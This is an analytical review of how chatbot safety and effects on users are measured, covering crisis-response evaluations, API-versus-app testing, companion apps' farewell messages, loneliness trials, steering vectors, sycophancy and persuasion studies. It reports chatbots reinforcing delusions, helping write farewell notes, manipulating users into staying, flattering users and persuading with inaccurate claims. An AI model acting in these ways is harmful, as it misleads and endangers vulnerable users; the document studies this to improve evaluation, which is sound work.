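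In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published an independent evaluation that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes had trouble with less clear-cut situations, such as a request for fiction or role-play about suicide. This suggests that the progress in developers' own scores is real for the situations developers focus on, but smaller in others.

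What a test counts matters as much as which cases it includes. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research in which chatbots recognised distress well but often failed to refer users to resources. A test for disallowed content records this omission only if the policy requires a referral. Otherwise, a model can get a perfect score after sending a suicidal user a kind, harmless message that doesn't mention a helpline.

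## Testing the chat product and its interface

OpenAI's live simulations and SIM-VAIL tested models without the consumer app's system prompt, memory, filters and screen design. Each of these can change what the model writes or how the user takes it, so an API score can make the product look better or worse than it is.

### What a test through the API leaves out

Suppose a user writes that they want to die, and the model answers kindly without mentioning a helpline. An evaluator using the API records a missing referral. In the app, a separate program might have placed a banner with a helpline number above the same reply, in which case the API result is too harsh. Or suppose the app's memory contains a note that the user distrusts doctors, and the model plays down the need to see one. An API test that starts with an empty history would miss this and give too favourable a result.

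The two routes can also give different answers to a plain factual question. Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* describes an early example. Through the API, Anthropic's Claude would not say whether climate change is a hoax and said there were "reasonable arguments on multiple sides". The company's consumer chatbot emphatically rejected the idea that climate change is a hoax.

Evaluators keep using APIs because a program can send thousands of messages to a known version of a model. Testing an app usually means typing by hand or getting special permission, and the company can change the app at any time. In comments published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), researchers from several universities asked for a rule requiring chatbot developers to provide API endpoints. Such a rule would solve this problem only if the endpoint ran the whole product, including its filters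 and memory.

### Transluce's comparison of apps and APIs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce privileged access for its August 2026 evaluation so that it could study how their APIs differ from their apps. Transluce wrote 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult cases. These users talked to 77 variants of models that eight developers had released between May 2024 and July 2026. The conversations contained more than a million messages, or about 20 per conversation.

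Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined and checked with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven are more exploratory, and Transluce identified them during the evaluation. Scores for these seven describe what the model did, but the behaviours' effects on people are less certain.

To make the simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns without the conversations themselves, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). This protected users' privacy, but Transluce had to rely on the companies' summaries. Transluce has published a template of its agreements with the three companies and a statement of how the terms may affect its independence. It has also released two datasets. SimMH-Chat contains the transcripts,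 judgements, personas and scoring criteria, and MHUsage describes how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health.

Because the users were simulated, Transluce could repeat the same profiles with different configurations of a model, which is impossible with real users. It found that, apart from banners showing crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the apps than through the API. This suggests that API tests of distressed users are less misleading than one might fear. The apps' other features could still have effects, since a helpful feature could cancel out a harmful one.

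Model generation made a much larger difference. Through the API, GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations, compared with about 2% to 36% for the newest models. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users reach human support. However, Transluce could not test the older models in the apps where most people had used them, because the companies had already removed them. The apps' instructions and safeguards may have led to different results.

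Most of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would write fiction about suicide even when details suggested that the story was about the user, and a few helped write farewell notes to relatives. Axios reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply, so a model may urge someone to seek support and also write the note. Older models more often produced only the harmful part. Fourteen separate scores can record this mixture, but a single safety score would hide it. A banner would add a helpline number to such a reply but would not remove the note.

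### Filters and explicit requests

Filters can make a larger difference when someone is openly trying to obtain harmful content. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) tested both APIs and web apps with 420 multi-turn attacks in English and French. In 145 of them (35%), the product generated the harmful content in full. The rate for Meta AI, Meta's consumer chatbot, was only 5%, because a classifier blocks harmful requests before the model can respond.

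But the most permissive system in the audit, at roughly two thirds, was also a consumer product. ChatGPT's app did better than its API, although the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy cautions that the effect of added protections is not always easy to interpret. The audit and Transluce's evaluation are compatible if filters recognise requests for dangerous instructions more reliably than they recognise replies that gradually accept a delusion.

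### System prompts and memory

Evaluators can easily isolate the effect of a system prompt by running the same model with different prompts. BambooHR's *AI chatbot safety guardrails study reveals flaws* describes HumaneBench, a benchmark that tests models under their default instructions, under instructions to protect users' wellbeing, and under instructions to disregard it. Nearly all the models encouraged unhealthy engagement even without instructions to disregard wellbeing. Hong and colleagues ran the same kind of test by adding an instruction to reason as a third person. These experiments measured how prompts change a model's text, but not how they affect users.

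Memory spares users from repeating themselves and lets the model tailor its replies. Jain and colleagues compared models' advice with and without a short user profile, which came close to isolating memory's effect on sycophancy, but they supplied the profile directly. A real memory feature selects what to store and when to retrieve it, and either step could strengthen or weaken the effect.

### ChatGPT for Teens before and after its launch

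On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, classifiers, settings and screen features, rather than a separate model, for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) treats the launch as a natural experiment. The organisation, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, had already tested teenage accounts in July and early August, and it ran the same prompts again from 25 August to 28 September, for a total of more than 4,000.

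The prompts included 390 about mental health. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these warranted a crisis resource, and testers then checked every reply.

| Replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
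| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Contained a question | nearly all | 13% |

The three-point fall in replies with any resource is small enough to be due to chance, but the averages hide large changes within topics. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, while on substance use it rose from 4% to 58%. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which warranted one. But clinicians judged much of the advice in the later replies sound.

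Common Sense Media acknowledges that a change in the underlying model could explain some of the differences. This is a serious possibility because OpenAI replaced the model for paying users in August. The new model's replies were about a fifth shorter on HealthBench, and the replies to the teenage accounts roughly halved in length. The test is good evidence of how the product behaved in September, which is what a parent needs to know, but weaker evidence that the teenage features caused the decline.

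Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have helped to separate the two causes:

effect of the teenage features = (teen after − teen before) − (adult after − adult before)

If hotline mentions had fallen by 10 points on teenage accounts and by 8 on adult accounts, the features would have caused only 2 of the 10 points. This holds only if a new model affects both kinds of account equally.

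### Questions, alerts and interruptions

Follow-up questions can have different purposes. "Are you safe right now?" helps establish how urgent a situation is, while an offer to continue with a related subject keeps the user in the chat. Common Sense Media found that safety questions had almost disappeared after the launch but that offers to continue remained, even in crisis conversations. In one, a tester described coincidences that felt personally meaningful, and ChatGPT invited the tester to keep talking about them. An evaluator therefore has to classify each question by its purpose, rather than just count question marks, and then check whether users answer it. Sayres and colleagues found that users often did not answer questions that appeared inside long replies.

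Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) had already identified follow-up questions at the end of replies as a way to prolong engagement. Neither assessment measured how much longer teenagers talk because of them.

The set-up of a product test can affect its result, as tests of parental alerts show. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and played teenagers in crisis for five minutes to an hour. One persona was a 14-year-old who asked for a plan to end her life. No parent received an alert. In the main tests, which ran for weeks, four alerts arrived. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on the severity of a single one.

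OpenAI replied that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that, so the failure is informative only for those linked longer. Linking every account for a day and then varying only its history would test OpenAI's explanation properly.

Some of the failures could only have been found by testing the app. During a conversation in which a tester reported hearing voices and not sleeping for four days, ChatGPT asked which of two replies the tester preferred. It asked for an App Store rating an hour into a discussion of disordered eating. After a tester described symptoms of psychosis and then claimed to have been joking, ChatGPT agreed to delete the disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended speaking to an adult.

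### Crisis banners and break reminders

A crisis banner is meant to show a helpline whatever the model writes, but it can work only if the software recognises the crisis. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a wellbeing app's online summary of published tests, reports that a consumer health chatbot displayed its banner in 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes two weaknesses in ChatGPT at the time. Classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, so they failed to block a reply. The model might also name a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that broke its safety rules. A banner that works independently of the model could still appear then, which makes it a useful second layer. But the number of banners shown does not measure how many people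 call the helpline, ignore it or feel dismissed.

Break reminders are supposed to interrupt very long sessions. In nearly 2,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens, testers saw two reminders, both in conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions in which they spread close to 400 prompts over several chats. The software seems to count messages within a chat, so a teenager who opens a new chat for every subject could use the app all evening without getting a reminder. The testers had no reason to stop when a reminder appeared, so the test could not show whether the reminders work.

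Lawmakers are already acting without such evidence. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills in American states this year, 16 of which became law, and Moen describes two state laws that require a crisis protocol. Evaluators can check whether a company has added a required feature much more easily than they can check whether the feature helps anyone.

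### Human-like wording, personas and typing

Companies give chatbots a warm tone, a name or a personality to make conversation easier and more pleasant. But this may lead users to believe that the system cares about them. OpenAI's rules say that ChatGPT should not suggest to users under 18 that it has feelings for them. Common Sense Media ran 168 prompts about friendship, romance and similar subjects, and most replies after the launch were practically the same as those before it. When a tester told ChatGPT that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to it, ChatGPT accepted the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

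Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, looked for such features in six chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Pi, Character.AI and Replika). In early 2025, one of them sent each chatbot the same ten prompts, took screenshots and noted recurring patterns. Claude told a user who felt lonely "I'm here for you", and a Character.AI persona accepted a proposal to start dating. Several products referred to stored information as a friend would, with phrases such as "You mentioned... before". Bhat and Long argue that these features give users the impression of being understood, although the chatbots do not understand them. The sixty interactions are enough to document that the features exist, but Bhat and Long did not try to show what effects they have.

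Most of the chatbots also display a reply gradually, as if someone were typing. Bhat and Long overstate the case when they call this artificial because the full reply is usually ready almost at once. A language model generates text piece by piece, and an app can display each piece as it arrives. But in earlier experiments by Bhat, simulated typing changed how competent, empathetic and trustworthy people found a system, even though it worked no better. The words on the screen can be identical with and without the animation, so a judge that reads only transcripts could not distinguish two products that people trust to different degrees.

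Bhat and Long propose countermeasures, including a switch to turn off the animation, a label on generated text and periodic reminders that the system has no feelings. They admit that warm replies may help people who are lonely or anxious, and that reminders could be uncomfortable, but expect the long-term benefit to outweigh this. The audit does not test that prediction. A reminder might correct a false belief, or a lonely user might experience it as a rejection.

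### Messages that discourage leaving

The best evidence about a single product feature is about how companion apps reply when users say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets and, in some datasets, in more than half of the longest conversations.

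The researchers then had GPT-4o hold 200 chats with each of six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. Two of the researchers classified the replies. PolyBuzz tried to keep the user from leaving in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The abstract reports an overall rate of 37% for 1,200 "real farewells", but GPT-4o wrote the users' messages, and the 37% leaves out Flourish. The rate for all six apps is 31%.

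To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a GPT-4 chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Software randomly chose one of six replies, five of which came from the apps. Participants could then leave immediately or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these replies (the neutral one was slightly different) in a short exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

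| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Readers' intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and forbids leaving | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that the user has not answered | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too early | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
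| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. The hint worked best, and readers were no more inclined to stop using an app that used it than one with a neutral goodbye. A company that relied on complaints to find manipulative messages would probably miss the hint.

Anyone looking only at usage figures could easily have mistaken the longer conversations for a sign that people were enjoying themselves. When De Freitas and colleagues repeated the test of the hint with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity but not enjoyment, and it worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. In the first experiment, the researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the person restated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the person was being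 polite.

The relative effect is large partly because so few people answered the neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the hint added 82 seconds. Anyone told that there is one more thing to say is also likely to ask what it is. Participants had to stay for 15 minutes and were told to say goodbye, so they were not leaving by choice. They also had no long relationship with Jessie. The experiment shows that one message can change behaviour immediately, but it did not test whether people return more often, sleep less or become lonelier.

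### Varying one feature at a time

The experiment with Jessie had most of what a clean test of a product feature needs. For a break reminder, such a test could run as follows:

1. The researchers give everyone the same model, system prompt and memory settings.
2. Software randomly assigns each participant to an app with the reminder or an otherwise identical app without it.
3. The researchers record the conversations, including whether people who take a break later resume in a new chat.
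4. They measure loneliness, sleep or another outcome before the trial, at the end and some weeks later.

The effect of the reminder on an outcome is the average outcome with the reminder minus the average without it. Researchers need to measure both the conversation and the user because a feature can change one without changing the other. A reminder might shorten chats but leave loneliness unchanged, while a typing animation can change trust without changing the text. If two features might influence each other, such as memory and a human-like persona, researchers need four groups: one with neither feature, one with each alone, and one with both.

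Few features have had a test of this kind.

| Feature | Tested with the model held fixed? | Effect on people measured |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes, by HumaneBench and Hong and colleagues | None |
| Memory | Yes, with a supplied profile, by Jain and colleagues | Ratings of political explanations |
| Crisis banner | Only as part of a whole app, by Transluce | None |
| Break reminder | No known test | None |
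| Reminder that the system is an AI | No known test | None |
| Human-like wording or persona | Audits only, by Common Sense Media and Bhat and Long | None |
| Typing animation | Yes, by Bhat | Perceived competence, empathy and trustworthiness |
| Follow-up questions | Only together with other changes, by Common Sense Media and Sayres and colleagues | Satisfaction |
| Reply to a goodbye | Yes, by De Freitas and colleagues | Time, messages, curiosity, enjoyment, anger and guilt |

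Researchers have also compared voice with text in a four-week trial, which measured people's wellbeing directly.

Cost helps to explain the gaps. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual level of significance, each group needs roughly

n = 16 / d²

participants, where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation. The hint's effect on time had a d of about 1, so the 200 or so people in each of Jessie's groups were more than enough. A reminder that changed loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation would need about 1,600 people per group, and they would have to use the app for weeks. Companies already run A/B tests on far more users than that. They could test a reminder in the same way, provided that they also asked a sample of users how they were doing and did not rely on time spent in the app.

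## Measuring effects on people in controlled experiments

The experiment with Jessie showed that a single reply can keep people in a conversation they have just said they are leaving. Showing that a chatbot makes people lonelier, more trusting or more certain of a belief takes more steps. A property of the model has to produce a behaviour, users have to perceive that behaviour, and a belief, feeling or action has to change as a result. Even if the model produces the behaviour, users may overlook it, or they may notice and enjoy it but be no better or worse off a month later.

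### How an experiment isolates the effect of a chatbot

Lonely people may turn to chatbots more often, so a survey that finds many lonely users cannot show what made them lonely. A randomised experiment assigns participants to groups by chance, so the groups start out alike on average, even in characteristics nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from how the researchers treated them.

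A control group shows what would have happened without the chatbot. In *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, Osmonbekov (2026) mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported a decline in loneliness. The decline could come from the chatbot, from contact with the programme's staff, or from timing, since people who join when they feel especially lonely tend to feel better later. Only a decline larger than the control group's is evidence that the chatbot reduced loneliness. The test of ChatGPT for Teens needed adult accounts for comparison for the same reason.

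Researchers usually measure feelings with established questionnaires before and after the experiment. They often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people differ from one another on the scale. They can also vary the dose between groups by changing the strength of the behaviour or the number of conversations. A follow-up some weeks later shows whether an effect lasts.

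### Loneliness and the choice of comparison

The most favourable results come from short conversations. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested versions of a chatbot that had been given different instructions. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's research magazine, reports that a version told to be useless had no effect on loneliness, while a helpful but unempathetic one reduced it slightly. Talking for 15 minutes with a helpful, empathetic and upbeat version reduced loneliness significantly, about as much as talking to another person did. A further study, in which people had such a conversation every day for a week, also found positive results.

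This is good evidence that the way a chatbot talks can change how people feel, because the versions differed in their instructions. But feeling less lonely straight after a friendly chat is different from being less lonely a month later. Longer trials have been less encouraging, and each used a different comparison:

- UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with first-semester university students. They texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote one sentence a day in a journal.
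- *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial by Guingrich and Graziano in which people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games.
- Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, compared text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, also varied whether conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended.
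- Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice. The control group carried on as usual.

The last column of the table estimates the smallest difference each trial had an 80% chance of detecting. It uses the formula n = 16 / d² and assumes equal groups, no dropouts and a simple comparison of final scores.

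| Comparison | People | Length | Loneliness | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot or journal | 296 in three groups | 2 weeks | No difference; only texting a student reduced it | 0.40 SD |
| Chatbot or word games | 183 | 3 weeks | No difference | 0.42 SD |
| Text or either voice | 981 | 4 weeks | No significant difference | 0.22 SD |
| Daily personal chats or usual routine | 12,365 | 4 weeks | Rose with the chatbot | 0.05 SD |

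The results are consistent with each other. If personal conversations with AI make people very slightly lonelier, only the French trial was large enough to detect it. Because that trial was so large, a statistically significant effect in it could also be too small for most people to notice.

The French trial also found lower life satisfaction, more depressive feelings and more dinners eaten alone in the chatbot group. According to Osmonbekov, that group nevertheless rated its conversations as more pleasant on average than the control group did. A company that asked users only whether they had enjoyed the chat would have concluded that the chatbot was good for them.

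However, the AI may not have caused the harm. Fréget and colleagues changed two things at once, since participants both talked to a machine and spent time every day on their personal lives. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that the conversations may sometimes prolong rumination, which a diary could also do. A control group that wrote about personal matters would have separated the two explanations. Participants also knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their answers. On the other hand, the control group was free to use AI, and some people in the chatbot group probably skipped days. Both would make the effect look smaller than it is.

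The trial by Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so it could compare types of chatbot use with each other but not with non-use. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use, although the conversations differed between conditions. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes on average. The trial did not randomly assign how long each person used it, so, as in a survey, heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

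Guingrich and Graziano found that people with a stronger wish to connect socially saw the companion as more human-like. People who saw it as more human-like also reported larger effects on their relationships with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the companion but not how human it seemed, so this link could reflect the kind of person who sees a chatbot as human-like. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

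### Adjusting how strongly a model seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed the whole chain from a model's properties to its users' health. They took the open model Llama-3.1-70B and trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the model towards a certain kind of behaviour. In this case, the behaviour was relationship-seeking, which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user. While the model is running, the software changes its internal state h to

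h′ = h + λv

where v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the model is very warm and personal, at λ = −1 it is cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaves as usual. The trial used these three doses as well as −0.5 and 0.5.

A system prompt could also make a model warm or cold, but participants could undo its effect. When researchers simulated users who asked a model to talk like a close friend or act more like a tool, models with prompted personalities changed by about 4 points on a ten-point scale. Models with a steering vector, at doses slightly stronger than those in the trial, changed by less than 0.25 points. In a separate study, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose increased.

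For the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version of the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Software also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or government policy, and to use a model that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again after a month without the model. The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding versions in the four-week trial.

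| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| Model is engaging (0–100) | +7.4 |
| Model is helpful (0–100) | +0.2, not significant |
| Feeling connected and understood (0–100) | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Seeing the model as a friend rather than a tool (0–100) | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious (0–100) | +4.9 |
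| Emotional health | 0.00 SD, not significant |
| Social health, including loneliness | +0.04 SD, not significant |

Relationship-seeking clearly changed how people saw the model, but after a month it had made no detectable difference to their health. The trial was large enough to make this result informative. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a larger average effect in either direction is unlikely. Some people may still have benefited while others suffered, since these effects would cancel out in an average.

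Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of about 0.5 and were lower at 1. Comparing only the warmest and coldest versions would have missed this peak.

The effects also changed with repeated exposure. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Sadness at the end of the week rose over the month, while the feeling of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the early stages of dependence, in which people want something more while liking it less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants and estimate that relationship-seeking produces one additional case for every 23 people exposed to it.

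The estimate of one additional case in 23 is more reliable than the 23% figure, which is not a rate of dependence. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, and some people will have shown the pattern by chance, but both influences should affect the warm and cold groups about equally.

People may rate their own sadness inaccurately, so the researchers also let participants choose at the end whether to leave immediately or spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. The 44% who said goodbye had reported much more sadness than the others (65.6 compared with 35.9), which suggests that the ratings reflected real attachment. But the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions did not differ significantly in how many people said goodbye, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. The result is therefore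 stronger evidence that the questionnaire is accurate than that warmth has an effect.

Dropouts can also distort a trial, for example if people who feel worse leave early and only the satisfied ones answer the final questions. In this trial, 91% of the people who had at least one conversation stayed to the end, and the dropout rate did not differ between groups, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the results.

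Users can notice a model's behaviour without it affecting their wellbeing, as happened with memory. Participants could easily tell whether the model remembered them, rating its memory at 83.6 out of 100 with the feature and 33.0 without it. The feature made the model seem slightly more like a friend and more conscious, but had no effect on participants' attachment to it or on their emotional or social health.

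After the month, people who had discussed personal problems had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than people who had discussed policy. To find out whether this was a harm or a missed benefit, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had only a single conversation. Those who had discussed personal problems for a month were no worse off than this baseline, while those who had discussed policy seemed better off. This comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned to the two studies. The published figures for the benefit of policy discussions are also inconsistent, since the estimate of 0.09 SD is near the bottom of its interval, which runs from 0.08 to 0.25.

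The steering vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. In separate tests, the rate of sycophantic answers rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, so some of the attachment may have come from flattery.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested the effects of sycophancy after first measuring how common it was in 11 models. In one test, they used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's verdict had gone against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

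To find out how such advice affects people, they had 800 adults each recall a real conflict from their own lives and discuss it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. They randomly assigned each participant to a version told to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

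Participants who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, in which 804 people imagined being the person in a written conflict and read a single reply. In the live conversations, participants also rated the sycophantic version's replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They trusted it more, and were as likely as the other group to describe the version they used in terms of objectivity.

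These experiments measured how a model's advice affects people, which Jain and colleagues did not do when they showed that a user profile can make a model more sycophantic. They also show why user ratings are a poor guide to a model's effects. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would move it towards the version that left people less willing to apologise.

However, the experiment had no neutral version for comparison. The other version told people they had behaved badly, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of flattery and criticism. Perhaps the sycophantic version changed nobody's mind and the critical one persuaded people to apologise. A third group with a balanced model, or ratings from before the conversation, would have shown how much each contributed. Not all the participants deserved criticism, because the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous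 conflicts.

Cheng and colleagues measured participants' intentions immediately after the conversation and did not check whether they later apologised. They avoided serious conflicts to limit distress, and they excluded more than half of the people they recruited for not recalling a conflict very similar to one of four examples. They found no trait that significantly changed the effect and suggest that anyone can be susceptible. This is plausible for ordinary disputes among online survey takers, but the study cannot show how flattery affects someone with delusions or in an abusive relationship.

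### Persuasion by conversation and by a single message

Researchers can measure the effect of conversation itself by giving one group a dialogue and another a fixed text with the same aim. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, as part of three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation with a model that was meant to persuade them. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

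A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.94 points (41%) more than a 200-word message written by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%). A message therefore moved people by about 7 points and a conversation by about 10. When the researchers followed up a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, or about 4 points.

A test that scored the persuasiveness of single messages would therefore underestimate these models. But the conversations were longer, averaging seven turns and nine minutes, and may have contained more information. Across the persuasion strategies tested, each additional factual claim was associated with 0.30 points more opinion change. If a conversation contained ten more claims than the message, the extra claims could account for about 3 points, or most of the advantage. Comparing the conversations with a text of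 the same length and content would show whether responding to the user adds to the persuasive effect.

The experiments also tested what makes a model persuasive. Instructing it to provide facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points, while giving it information about the user added only 0.43 points. Training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so people who change their opinions are not necessarily better informed.

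Persuasion is easier to study than loneliness because opinions on a particular issue can change measurably within minutes. This makes large samples affordable and lets researchers compare AI with people under the same conditions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with random online workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than even the experts. The dialogue was in writing, so the result might not apply to spoken debate.

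### From simulated dialogues to human perceptions

A trial that lasts a month and requires thousands of people is impractical for every new version of a model. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, developed a cheaper test and then checked with people whether it measured something they noticed. The test, AnthroBench, counts 14 behaviours that may lead users to see a model as human, in four categories:

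- *Personhood:* the model uses first-person pronouns or otherwise talks about itself as a person.
- *Physical embodiment:* the model writes as if it had a body.
- *Internal states:* the model claims to have feelings or other experiences.
- *Relationship-building:* the model expresses empathy, validates the user or otherwise behaves like a friend.

The researchers wrote 30 questions for each category, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" A language model then adapted each of the 120 questions to eight scenarios covering friendship, life coaching, career development and everyday planning. This produced 960 opening messages. In one scenario, the simulated user describes feeling burnt out and missing childhood before asking the question.

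Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user and continued each conversation for five turns, without trying to make the target model fail. Three judge models from different companies then checked every reply for each of 13 behaviours. Each judge rated the reply three times, and its most common answer became its vote. A behaviour counted as present if at least two judges voted for it. Software counted the first-person pronouns.

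The four target models, all from 2024, behaved similarly. Each validated the user in more than half of its messages and used first-person pronouns in more than half. Human-like behaviour was most common in friendship and life coaching, where users are also most likely to be looking for emotional support.

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that tests need several turns. But part of this result arises because later turns give a behaviour more chances to appear. If a behaviour had a 30% chance of appearing in every reply, regardless of the earlier conversation, 64% of its first appearances in five-turn conversations would come after the first turn. A single-reply test that repeated its prompts often enough would also find such a behaviour.

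One human-like reply made another more likely, especially for the rarer claims to have feelings or a body, which is stronger evidence for testing whole conversations. The subject of the conversation could still explain some of this, because a question about childhood may invite several such replies in a row.

To test whether people notice these behaviours, the researchers instructed Gemini 1.5 Pro to show either many or few of them. AnthroBench scores confirmed that the two versions differed in all four categories. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,101 people to talk with one version for 10 to 20 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated how human-like the chatbot was and described it in a short paragraph.

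On a five-point scale, the average rating was 4.0 for the version with many human-like behaviours and 3.25 for the other. According to the published test statistics, if one person were picked at random from each group, the person with the more human-like version would give the higher rating about 71% of the time. The difference was much smaller in the paragraphs, where software estimated from the wording how far people described the chatbot as a "he" or "she" rather than an "it". On this measure, the person with the more human-like version would score higher in only about 52% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. The difference was statistically significant, but the two groups described the chatbot in almost the same way.

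The study shows that behaviour affected how people perceived two extreme versions of one model, but not that people would notice the smaller differences between the four commercial models. Because the two versions differed in all four categories, the study cannot identify which behaviour was responsible. If it was validation and empathy, stopping a model from claiming to have had a childhood might not change how people see it. The study did not measure loneliness, dependence or any other effect on wellbeing.

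### When a behaviour score can replace a trial

Doctors use blood pressure as a stand-in for stroke risk because research has linked the two and blood pressure is much easier to measure. A chat model's behaviour score could be used the same way if trials had shown how people's outcomes change with the score.

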